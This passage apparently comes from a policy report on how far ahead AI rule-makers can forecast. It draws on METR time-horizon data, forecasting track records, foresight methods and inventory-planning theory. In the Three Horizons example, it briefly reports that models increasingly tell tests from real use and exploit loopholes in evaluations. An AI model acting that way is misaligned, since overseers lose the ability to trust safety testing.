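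The two results are consistent. If every human time is too short by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too low by that proportion, and the trend line moves down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

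METR's curve also assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the number of minutes a human needs for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), estimating the relationship from the data instead. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's graph.

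This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score that does not convert difficulty into human time, and after rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's graph seems to track real improvement on these tasks, even if the conversion into hours is rough.

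A more serious problem for forecasts is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If difficulty barely rises over another range of task lengths, say between one week and one month, the task time horizon will jump after a small gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply over some range, the horizon will barely move while models keep getting better.

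METR had little data on long tasks when it made these estimates. Its January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. In a March note, METR (2026) adds that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Forecasters also cannot tell from past data which kind of curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth models to METR's January data. All four described the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

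### From doubling time to forecast range

A wrong starting level distorts a forecast less than a wrong growth rate does. If estimates of today's horizons are 2.3 times too high, the trend is about 1.2 doublings too far ahead. At 3.6 months per doubling, any milestone will arrive a little over four months later than forecast, however distant it is.

An error in the growth rate keeps compounding. Suppose two doubling times, d₁ and d₂, are both plausible, and d₁ is the shorter. Forecasts that start from the same level differ after time t by a factor of

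2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

METR's January doubling-time estimates of 89 and 131 days come from the same data and differ only in whether the trend starts in 2024 or 2023, respectively. Forecasts based on them differ fourfold after about 18 months. If the long-run figure of 196 days is also plausible, the highest and lowest forecasts differ fourfold after about 11 months.

A body that can accept a fourfold error therefore has a forecast range of roughly 11 to 18 months for this measure. The range is about 5 to 9 months for a twofold error and 18 to 30 months for a tenfold error. These ranges are probably too long, because they assume that one of the three doubling times will hold throughout.

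### Forecasts and what happened

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The best model measured by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a task time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case recent progress was faster. The 20th percentile of the forecast was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

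In February, METR published its next measurement of an Anthropic model, putting Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The pace implied by the median forecast would have reached that level in late July. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A carefully reasoned forecast for less than a year ahead had risen more than fourfold in seven weeks.

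The February measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not rely on the exact number. The raw results were more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time.

Cotra also doubts that the unit will stay meaningful. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, whereas a team can divide a month's software project among its members. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a forecast of "1,000 hours" would be little more informative than a forecast of 80. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project.

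Other forecasters expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the curve as reaching four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes.

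Forecasts of when AI will reach a particular milestone can be off by years. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist said 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025.

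| Forecast | Made | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | about 10 years too late |
| Olympiad gold, specialists | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | about 5 years too late |
| Fast scenario recalled by Greenblatt | before August 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3.5 times too high |
| *AI 2027*, 80% reliability | April 2025 | 4 hours by end of 2025 | 25 min in August | nearly 10 times too high, with four months left |
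| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | about 12 hours in February | over 4 times too low, on Cotra's revised guess |

These are a few well-known cases, and a full record might look better. But the errors run in both directions, so rule-makers cannot correct for them by always assuming faster progress. Forecasts of a change in pace have no better record so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, estimated growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure also implies growth of ten times a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by then, though it could still come by the end of 2027.

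A forecast can be too high on one measure and too low on another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario *AI 2027* with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's research work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those the companies reported. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that reality is several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

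When Naam extended METR's own trend, the gaps were smaller but still large, with task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam blames the charts, but METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy ones. Naam also had to estimate the METR figures from a different index of AI ability. The comparison therefore does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, but it does show how badly a legislator could go wrong by reading the task time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an ordinary office.

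### Ranges for different quantities

The ranges below are judgements based on this record, not measurements.

| Quantity | Forecast range | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | two to four years | delays and cancelled projects |
| Number of models above a compute threshold | about three years, within a factor of three | changes in how developers train models |
| Task time horizon on checkable software tasks | about a year, within a factor of four | changes in the doubling time |
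| Date of a particular achievement | no dependable range | surprise advances |
| Skill at tasks that need judgement | not yet known | too short a record |
| Harm caused by AI | no dependable range | depends on people as well as models |

Physical projects are the easiest to foresee because their builders commit early. A company that wants to open a large data centre in 2029 has to find land, apply for permits, secure electricity and order equipment well before then, and much of this leaves a public record. Companies sometimes cancel projects or finish them late, but they cannot build a power station without people knowing in advance. A legislature worried about the electricity used by data centres can therefore plan several years ahead with some confidence.

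Forecasts of how many models will cross a compute threshold are less secure. Kumar and Manning forecast the number for the end of 2028 more than three years in advance, and the upper end of their range is about three times the lower end. The task time horizon cannot be forecast that precisely so far ahead. Kumar and Manning's forecast still depends on developers continuing to put more computing into training.

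The modest training runs that Kaplan disclosed and Ord's rule for trading training against inference both suggest that forecasts of computing power are a weak basis for forecasting capabilities. Someone who had known in 2023 exactly how many data centres would exist in 2026 would still not have known that models would improve so much by computing for longer when they answer.

Risks are harder to forecast than capabilities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding at all would matter far more than succeeding more often. The same is true of some dangers. A model that helps an amateur build a biological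 weapon one time in fifty is already a serious problem, but a measure based on a 50% success rate would give little sign of it.

Harm depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on who has access to it, what they want, and how well others defend themselves. An official can reasonably expect models to be better at writing software in a year, and better still in three, but nobody can responsibly predict the year in which AI will first cause a given kind of disaster, or rule one out. A body making rules for five or ten years ahead therefore cannot base them on one forecast of capabilities, and will need methods that consider several possible futures.

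## How foresight practitioners choose a time horizon

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. Governments, armed forces and large companies have practised it for decades and have settled habits about how far ahead to look. Most of those habits come from subjects that change more slowly than AI, such as transport, food and population.

### The main methods

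The UK Government Office for Science's manual for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), sets out twelve methods, including four of the five below. The running times come mostly from that manual, and the spans are rough judgements.

| Method | What it produces | Span it suits | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | early signs of change | signs visible now, with effects later | several weeks, or continuous |
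| Trend analysis | a line extended from past data | as long as the causes of the trend last | short, if the data exist |
| Scenarios | about four contrasting futures | often ten years or more | several weeks |
| Backcasting | steps leading back from a goal | up to the date of the goal | part of a longer project |
| Three Horizons | a map of declining and emerging practices | often 10 to 30 years | half a day, plus preparation |

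Horizon scanning collects developments that have already happened, so its name is slightly misleading. In the Office's version, each member of a small team writes one page a week about a development that might matter, such as an odd research result or a new product, so ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. The team then sorts the findings by likelihood and impact, and keeps the unlikely ones that would do great damage. Scanning is useful only to a body that can act on the findings. A scan in the autumn of 2024 would have picked up OpenAI's o1, a model whose answers improved when it computed for longer. That was too late to change the text of the EU AI Act but early enough to start revising its compute threshold.

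Trend analysis projects past measurements forward, as METR does with the task time horizon. The Government Office for Science warns that such projections assume the system will keep working as it does now, so they become less reliable over longer periods. For AI, they may become unreliable within about a year.

Scenarios are meant for the period after that. Participants list the forces that could change their policy area and place each one on a grid by importance and certainty. They plan directly for the important and fairly certain ones. The important but uncertain ones become the axes of a new grid, and two axes give four futures. Participants then test a proposed policy in each future to see where it fails.

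For example, officials could have tested a compute threshold like the EU's against uncertainty about where AI progress would come from and how many developers would lead.

| | Few leading developers | Many leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress comes mainly from more training | the threshold finds the right models | it finds them, but there are too many to supervise closely |
| Progress comes mainly from more computing per answer | it misses some, but officials could still list the developers | it misses some, and nobody has a full list |

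Even without predicting o1, planners could have seen that the threshold works properly in only one of the four futures. Adding a second test that did not depend on training compute, like the AI Act's evaluations, would have been an obvious step. But it is easy to pick the right axes in hindsight. A group in 2021 might not have thought of compute per answer at all, and scenarios do not protect against an uncertainty that nobody in the group raises.

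Backcasting starts from a desired future and works out what would have to happen first. Suppose a government wants trained inspectors checking high-risk AI systems by January 2030. If training takes a year, it has to hire them by January 2029, so it needs to find the money in 2028 and pass the law creating their agency in 2027. This doesn't require a forecast of AI. Backcasting would have been useful for the EU's high-risk duties, which were delayed because standards and national authorities were not ready. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) recommends it for building consensus, and suggests that the changes needed may be smaller than people imagine. They may also be larger, which a legislature would want to know before it sets a start date.

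### Three Horizons, with an AI question

Three Horizons began as a business tool in a 1999 management book about how companies can grow over the short, medium and long term. According to Future Stewards, Tony Hodgson, Andrew Curry and Bill Sharpe reworked it for a UK government study of transport infrastructure whose reports came out in 2006. Curry and Hodgson reviewed its development in a 2008 paper.

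In the reworked version, the horizons are ways of doing things that all exist at the same time in different amounts. In *Three horizons*, Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues (2016) describe a present pattern that fits its surroundings less and less, an emerging pattern that will eventually replace it, and a set of experiments in between. Established interests absorb some of these experiments, while other experiments clear the way for the new pattern. Solar panels, for example, might turn households into energy producers, or existing energy companies might take control of them.

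Suppose a ministry asks who should check that a powerful AI model is safe before the public relies on it. The method has five steps.

1. **Present concerns.** Developers mostly test their own models before release. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing is becoming less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.
2. **Hopes for the future.** Participants describe what they would like instead. Some might want a regulator that approves models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Others might prefer a public body that keeps testing models after release. The map can hold both, since the participants don't have to agree.
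3. **Examples that already exist.** Medicines and aviation have outside inspectors, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write AI companies' voluntary safety practices into law.
4. **Experiments under way.** Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If companies write these policies and judge their own compliance, the frameworks may prop up the present pattern by making a law seem unnecessary. If a law requires the frameworks and outsiders check them, they lead towards a new one.
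5. **What to keep.** Developers know their models best, so they will probably do much of the testing under any arrangement.

The ministry might conclude that it should next give outside testers a legal right of access, but it would still not know when self-testing will stop being good enough. Practitioners disagree about whether the method should use dates at all. The Government Office for Science draws the map on a time axis running to 2050, and Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026) suggests starting descriptions of the ideal future with "In ten years". *Deepening Futures with System Structure* (Hodgson and Sharpe, 2007) bases the horizons on the structure of a system instead of the calendar. The undated version seems safer for AI, because people have been bad at forecasting the dates of particular achievements.

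It is hard to say how well the method works. Sharpe and colleagues draw on about 180 uses of it, but they developed it themselves and say they are not testing its effectiveness.

### How far ahead governments look

The Government Office for Science tells officials to look 10, 20 or more years ahead, past the next policy cycle and election. Its *Case study* explains that departments often make decisions that affect people for decades, and that forecasts based on past trends assume the world will stay broadly the same.

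British projects vary a good deal around that advice. The Food Standards Agency asked experts about changes in the food system over ten years, and a study of life in a net-zero society looked to 2050. The transport study that used Three Horizons looked 50 years ahead, with good reason, because investments in transport infrastructure can last 50 to 100 years. Of these projects, it has the horizon most clearly based on how long the decisions would last.

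Other governments also look well beyond the next election. Finland's government sends parliament a report on the future once each electoral term. The report looks roughly 10 to 20 years ahead, so its planning horizon is several times the government's decision cycle. A Welsh law sets national goals for 2050 and requires policymakers to consider the long term. Canada's federal foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, has also worked on much shorter spans. In 2024 it ranked 35 possible disruptions and estimated that the top one, people no longer being able to tell what is true, could arrive in about three years.

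Singapore has one of the oldest government foresight programmes. Like most countries with established programmes, it has a central foresight unit. The OECD reports that in Finland's experience, foresight works best inside the ordinary work of ministries. A central unit that controls the process too tightly can become slow and lose touch with practical problems. This is a particular danger for AI, where a year's delay can make the work obsolete.

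### Why five to fifty years

Brier (2005) and Nordlund (2012) examined the time horizons that futures researchers use, both in the journal *Futures*. The normal range is 5 to 50 years, according to the University of Turku's *Time and Possibility*, which draws on both papers. Brier collected reasons for the lower and upper limits.

Researchers avoid shorter spans partly because they think too little can change in a few years to produce a really different future. Other reasons are less scholarly: the field grew out of military and national planning, paying clients influence the choice of span, and academics wanted to distinguish themselves from media commentators who discuss the near future.

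Clients rarely need a horizon longer than 50 years. Audiences cannot relate to a future that distant, and the results start to sound like science fiction. Longer horizons also make forecasting harder. People change the future by reacting to what they hear about it, and their reactions and the future become more entangled as the horizon grows.

Practitioners seem to choose shorter horizons than theory allows. Bauer (2018), in *When is the future*, studied 25 Austrian exercises in foresight, technology assessment and environmental assessment. They frequently looked 10 to 20 years ahead and never more than 50, and Bauer found an overall tendency to shorten the horizon, which defeats the purpose of such exercises. Ten years may be what most people mean by "the future". When Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, surveyed 572 people in 24 countries about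 what the word brought to mind, the median answer was 10 years away and the average was 15.

These reasons don't all apply equally well to AI. The argument for a five-year minimum largely fails, because AI went from the first ChatGPT to models that work through long software projects in under four years. But forecasting becomes difficult much sooner for AI than for roads.

The Turku essay argues that researchers should first decide what kind of claim they need and then see how far ahead they can support it, rather than starting with a date, as is usual, and asking what is possible by then. They may not get very far if they need a future that follows from credible assumptions, but they can go much further if it only has to be consistent with what they know. For example, a ministry could use detailed scenarios of AI for the next three years and only rough ones for the ten after that, because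 it knows less about 2036 than about 2029.

### Foresight on AI

Foresight on AI tends to use shorter spans. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* draws on new OECD scenarios to consider how AI capabilities might develop by 2030, four years after publication. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or level off by then, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

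Four years is a sensible limit for describing what models might do, but it is too short for some government decisions. If a government started work on a law in December 2026 and took as long as the EU has taken with its hiring and lending rules, the law would first apply in July 2033. Scenarios that end in 2030 would stop before then, so the government would have to extend the scenarios in rougher form or write a law that takes effect sooner.

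The report's yearly timetable has a similar problem. World leaders asked for a shared evidence base at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the second edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A reader relying on the first edition in January 2026 would have underestimated this length by a factor of about three. The team published two shorter "Key Updates" between the full editions, in October and November 2025. Bengio said the field moves too quickly for one publication a year and can change significantly within months or even weeks. The updates keep readers current on the state of AI, but they do not extend the outlook beyond 2030.

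*Governing rapid technological change*, a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, used several time horizons, depending on the question: the next few years, the end of the decade, the next ten years and the next two decades. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts see the group's combined answers between rounds, which tends to bring their views closer together, whereas a Policy Delphi aims to map disagreement. Researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 responded: 22 in one round and 19 in the next, including 12 who answered both.

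Of those who answered, 81% thought AI would probably outpace governments over ten years. While 86% thought robust global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% thought it likely. On whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof, 34% thought it likely and 43% were neutral. Asked what would keep regulation up to date, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, and 78% rated updating the law through secondary rules as important. Supervised trials of new products, which EU policymakers favour, came last of six options. These experts evidently expected more from competent authorities that can revise rules than from clever drafting.

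Such percentages need care because each round had about 20 respondents, so one person accounts for roughly five points. Industry supplied two respondents in the first round and one in the second. The survey also shows how long careful foresight can take. The experts answered in mid-2024, before o1 appeared, but the article discusses the EU's Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, so officials could not read the final version until well over a year after the survey.

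### Whether foresight changes decisions

The evidence that foresight improves government decisions is limited, as School of International Futures found in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study of eight countries commissioned by the UK government. The study draws on interviews, a literature review and a workshop with practitioners. Policymakers said they valued foresight, but it was much harder to trace a particular policy change to a particular piece of work, partly because the benefits arrive long after the project ends, when many other things have also changed.

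The School trains and advises governments in foresight, so it had every reason to find strong evidence if any existed, but the evidence it offers is weak. It notes that Singapore recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations. But Singapore also had large financial reserves and an unusually capable civil service, and one country's recovery cannot show whether these or foresight mattered. The pandemic is a more telling case, and it points the other way. Many foresight exercises before 2020 had identified a pandemic as a key issue, but governments still failed to act on it or keep paying attention.

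In the Government Office for Science's *Update the Futures Toolkit* (2023), James Ancell, who headed foresight at the UK's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, describes the same weakness, saying that the final step to action "is too often missed, or rushed". The Office recommends involving decision-makers throughout, rather than just handing them a report at the end. It also accepts that the effect will be hard to prove afterwards, since the result is often that a bad idea was avoided.

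Better evidence comes from companies. In a 2018 study, René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum assessed how well firms' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008, then compared the firms' performance in 2015. The better-prepared firms were more profitable and had grown faster in market value. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that the firms took up foresight because they were already rich. But well-managed companies probably do many things well, including foresight, so the study does not establish that foresight caused the profits. It is also unclear what the findings imply for ministries, which have no share price and cannot easily leave a declining market.

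### Scenarios and short deadlines

Busy officials object, with good reason, that nobody with a deadline next month will read a scenario for 2045. The School of International Futures found that daily pressures drown out demand for long-term thinking. Workshop leaders quoted in Trellis' *How long-term futures thinking helps with strategy now* often hear "Long-term for us is two years!" from participants. University of Turku's *The Notion of Time-Need in Futures Research* (2024) points out that scenario planning is also slow, since it needs research, analysis and often consultation. *Aligning the times* adds that policymakers can feasibly use evidence only if it fits how they think about time.

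If a minister wants a policy in three months, it can only rest on work that somebody has already done. The Government Office for Science recommends three to six months for a Delphi study alone, so an official who starts one on receiving the request will probably miss the deadline. But testing a draft policy against existing scenarios takes one day, plus some preparation. Short deadlines are therefore a reason to keep a set of scenarios ready. Preparing the people involved also helps. *Setting the scene for discussing innovation policy directions* (2025) concludes that foresight can bring participants' knowledge, expectations and timetables into line before they discuss policy.

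This reply is persuasive for transport or pensions, where a good set of scenarios may last a decade, but less so for AI, where scenarios go out of date quickly. A set written in early 2024 that assumed progress would come from ever larger training runs would have been misleading by the end of that year. An AI ministry would probably have to revise its scenarios at least once a year, and sooner if its scanners found something like o1. That is a real burden, but a modest one compared with drafting a major law around the wrong kind of model.

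## How to work out the horizon a decision needs

A rule-maker can work out the horizon from the decision itself, rather than starting with a date as foresight projects usually do. The horizon is the lead time (how long the rule takes to make) plus the service period (how long it stays in place), and earlier rules of the same kind show roughly how long each lasts. A committee that takes three years to write a standard and leaves it unchanged for three more needs a six-year horizon. This becomes a problem when the horizon is longer than anyone can usefully forecast AI.

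### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A decision should fit conditions for as long as it is in force.
2. Forecasts of AI capabilities lose most of their value beyond some range, which is about a year for the task time horizon.
3. Many laws and standards have to hold for much longer than that.
4. So their content has to depend less on the forecast, or somebody has to revise them sooner, or the decision has to wait.

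Requiring a rule to fit for its whole life is too strict, because the good it does early on can outweigh the harm it does later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule does 10 units of good a year for three years and then 2 units of harm a year for the seven years before anyone repeals it. The total is 30 − 14 = 16, so a legislature that insisted on ten good years would have rejected a worthwhile rule. Repealing it after year three would have brought the total to 30, so there is as much reason to revise an imperfect rule as to pass it. The argument for passing one fails when the later harm is large, for instance because the old rule gives false assurance or blocks a better one.

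Anyone who trusts METR's trend line will dispute the claim about forecasts. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time. In a January METR note, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper stands by its long-run slope and its main extrapolation, that AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. But by November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Going from a week to a month takes about two more doublings, so at the current pace AI would reach the one-month milestone around the middle of 2027.

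But past data cannot show whether the slope will change, and forecasts can depend heavily on that. METR's note describes a well-known model of AI timelines in which one parameter sets how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder. There is little data to estimate this parameter, and changing it moves the arrival of what the modellers call an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

Lawyers have a better answer to the third premise. They argue that a law's wording can last while its application changes. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes this case in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* Courts have applied old law to new technology for centuries. American authorities have already used anti-discrimination and consumer protection law against AI systems, in a Justice Department case over bias in Meta's housing advertisements and a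 Federal Trade Commission settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Massachusetts needed only an advisory from its attorney general to make clear that existing law covers AI.

This works for duties stated in general terms, such as a ban on discrimination. But a judge cannot read 10^25 as 10^24, or add a new product to a closed list. The premise holds for the specific parts of a rule, which usually rest on an unstated forecast.

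A single law can combine all three responses described in the conclusion. Its general duties can stay in place for ten years, officials can change its numbers every year, and legislators can leave out a duty that nobody yet knows how to write.

### What inventory planners worked out

Operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should schedule work and allocate resources, has a theory of how far ahead a planner needs to look. The theory began with warehouses, where a manager pays a fixed setup cost for each order and a storage cost for each unit held. Ordering more at a time reduces setup costs but increases storage costs. The best size for the first order depends on future demand, but not necessarily on demand years ahead.

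Often it does not. Wagner and Whitin (1958), in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, showed that a planner can sometimes find the best early decisions without data on all the later periods. Sethi and Chutani (2024), in *Forecast and decision horizons in a commodity trading model*, give short definitions of the two ideas involved. The decision horizon is an initial stretch of time in which the best decisions do not depend on forecasts beyond some later point. The forecast horizon is that later point. (Some writers, Wagner among them, call the decision horizon a "planning horizon", a narrower use of the phrase than how far ahead a body chooses to look.)

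The forecast horizon is how far ahead a planner needs to see to make the next decision well. It is easy to confuse with the forecast range, which is how far ahead anyone can see. If the planner needs to see two years ahead and forecasts are good for three, the planner can make the next decision well even if nobody knows anything about year ten.

### A small case

Suppose each order costs 100 to set up, storage costs 1 per unit per period, and customers will want 50 units in period 1, 60 in period 2 and 90 in period 3. Four plans are worth comparing.

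| Plan | Setup cost | Storage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order all 200 in period 1 | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Order 50 in period 1 and 150 in period 2 | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Order 110 in period 1 and 90 in period 3 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Order 50, then 60, then 90 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The cheapest plan orders 110 units now and orders again in period 3. Because the second order falls in the last period the manager has looked at, Wagner and Whitin's result means that the decisions before it stay best whatever demand turns out to be from period 4 onwards. *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"* (Wagner, 2004) gives the same rule with a 50-period example, where a best plan for the first five periods orders in period 5, which settles the decisions for the first four.

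The table shows why. Each unit that customers want in period 4 or later costs 1 less to store if the manager buys it in period 3 rather than period 2, and 2 less than if he buys it in period 1. The plan with a fresh order in period 3 is already 30 cheaper, and later demand can therefore only widen its lead. The manager has a forecast horizon of three periods and a decision horizon of two. If costs stay the same, he can buy 110 units today with complete confidence, without knowing anything about demand in period 4.

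Planning three periods ahead does not always settle the first order. If period 3's demand is 30 instead of 90, the best three-period plan is a single order of 140. That is still the right first order if demand in period 4 is 100, but if it is only 40, the manager should order 110 now and 70 in period 3. He therefore has to look further ahead before he can choose the first order.

Federgruen and Tzur tested 435 problems of this kind in *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (1994) and found that a short forecast was often enough. In most groups of problems, the typical forecast horizon contained only two orders, counting the one in period 1, and the stretch of settled decisions was typically about half as long as that horizon. Forecast horizons were shorter when costs and demand varied more from one period to the next, because large differences make some period an obviously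 good time to order. This doesn't mean that volatile technologies are easier to plan for, because the planner in these problems already had the data on how costs and demand would vary, and nobody has the equivalent data for AI.

When Federgruen and Tzur found no forecast horizon, they worked out how much more each possible first step could cost, at worst, than a plan made with perfect foresight. They then recommended a step for which that extra cost was small enough to accept. Legislators could do a rough version of this by asking which first step they would regret least.

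### What carries over to rules

A body can settle a first step without knowing the far future, as long as the step would be the same in every future it cannot rule out. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants public institutions' arrangements to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and a first step can be checked against those three futures. Hiring people who can test models passes the check. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, somebody would still have to examine the models already in use, and faster progress makes testers more necessary. Fixing the exact level of computing power that will trigger a company's duties in 2032 fails the check, but nobody has to fix that number now.

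Setup cost also has an important counterpart in law-making, which is the staff time, bargaining and political favours that go into reopening a law. Suppose each order in the example costs 300 instead of 100. The single large order now costs 540 and the previously cheapest plan costs 660, so the manager should buy everything at once, which leaves him more exposed to a wrong forecast of period 3. Federgruen and Tzur saw the same pattern in their tests, where higher average setup costs generally came with longer forecast horizons. Similarly, if a law is very hard to reopen, legislators will sensibly try to cover everything in one statute, and they will then need a forecast that nobody can give them. Making a law easier to reopen reduces how far ahead they have to see.

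The comparison has limits. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* (Chand, Hsu and Sethi, 2002) classifies more than 200 papers on these horizons, most of which concern inventory, production, factory capacity, machine replacement and warehousing. In these models, the manager's order does not change what customers want, but companies do change their products in response to a rule, as Nvidia did with its chips. The manager can also always place another order at a known price, whereas a legislature may not get another chance to act for years. Even within warehousing, Wagner notes that a seemingly minor change, such as a limit on production or storage capacity, can make the problem much harder.

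### Rolling planning

Most firms that plan production look a fixed number of periods ahead, carry out only the first period's decision, then look the same distance ahead again with newer data. They do this without waiting for proof that the first decision is safe. Sethi and Sorger, in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, explain why this makes sense. Forecasts cost money, and forecasts of the more distant future are more expensive or less reliable, so it can be best to buy a short forecast each period and leave the rest until later.

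The evidence for the practice is reasonably good, at least for factories. Sethi and Sorger cite 1977 simulations by Kenneth Baker which suggested that rolling schedules were quite efficient, with some exceptions. Wagner adds that when managers plan this way, an approximate method may beat an exact one. Perfecting the later part of a plan is wasted effort if new data will overturn it. A government could reasonably draw the same conclusion about a detailed ten-year AI strategy.

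But constant revision causes disruption. Production planners call it "nervousness" when small changes in a master schedule cause large changes in everything that depends on it, and firms often freeze part of the schedule to prevent this. Companies under a changing law have a similar problem. The Dispatch quotes Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, on a Texas bill that required developers to update their compliance documents whenever they substantially modified a system. Leading language models change in this way almost monthly, so on Ball's reading the companies would have had to rewrite the documents constantly. A rule-maker who wants to revise often should probably also promise that some parts of the rules will stay fixed for a stated period.

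### Counting doublings

For AI, a rough calculation shows how much a forecast has to carry. The inputs are the required horizon and the doubling time.

doublings = required horizon ÷ doubling time

growth in task length = 2^doublings

The figures below illustrate the method and are not forecasts. They use the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November and the older long-run figure of about seven months.

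| Decision | Span in months | Doubling time in months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule under six-monthly review | 6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | about 3-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to adoption | 38 | 7 | 5.4 | about 43-fold |
| Six-year standard, slower pace | 72 | 7 | 10.3 | about 1,250-fold |
| Six-year standard, current pace | 72 | 3.6 | 20 | about a million-fold |

If task length triples between reviews, officials who wrote a rule with four-hour tasks in mind would face twelve-hour tasks at the next review, and could probably adjust. But the planning horizon also has to include the time it takes to change the rule. If officials review the rule every six months and then need a year to amend it, the horizon is 18 months, and task length doubles five times, a 32-fold increase.

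METR's data cover the 38 months that lawmakers spent on the AI Act, from April 2021 to June 2024, so the 43-fold figure is a fair rough measure of how much task lengths grew in that time. It probably overstates how much more able the models became, because some of that growth was in the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified between 2 and 30 minutes.

The million-fold figure does not describe any real task. Starting from a working week, it implies a task that would take one person about 21,000 years, and nobody could time a person on that. METR's tasks are coherent pieces of work that people cannot easily split up and do in parallel, and no real project of that size is like that. Switching from one defensible doubling time to the other also changes the answer more than 800-fold. The calculation therefore provides no information about AI in six years' time, and the honest thing for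 a standards committee to write is that it does not know.

The trouble starts well before a million-fold increase. In the January note, METR calls speculation about the effects of months- or years-long task time horizons "fraught". If a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or do the whole job alone, because METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person.

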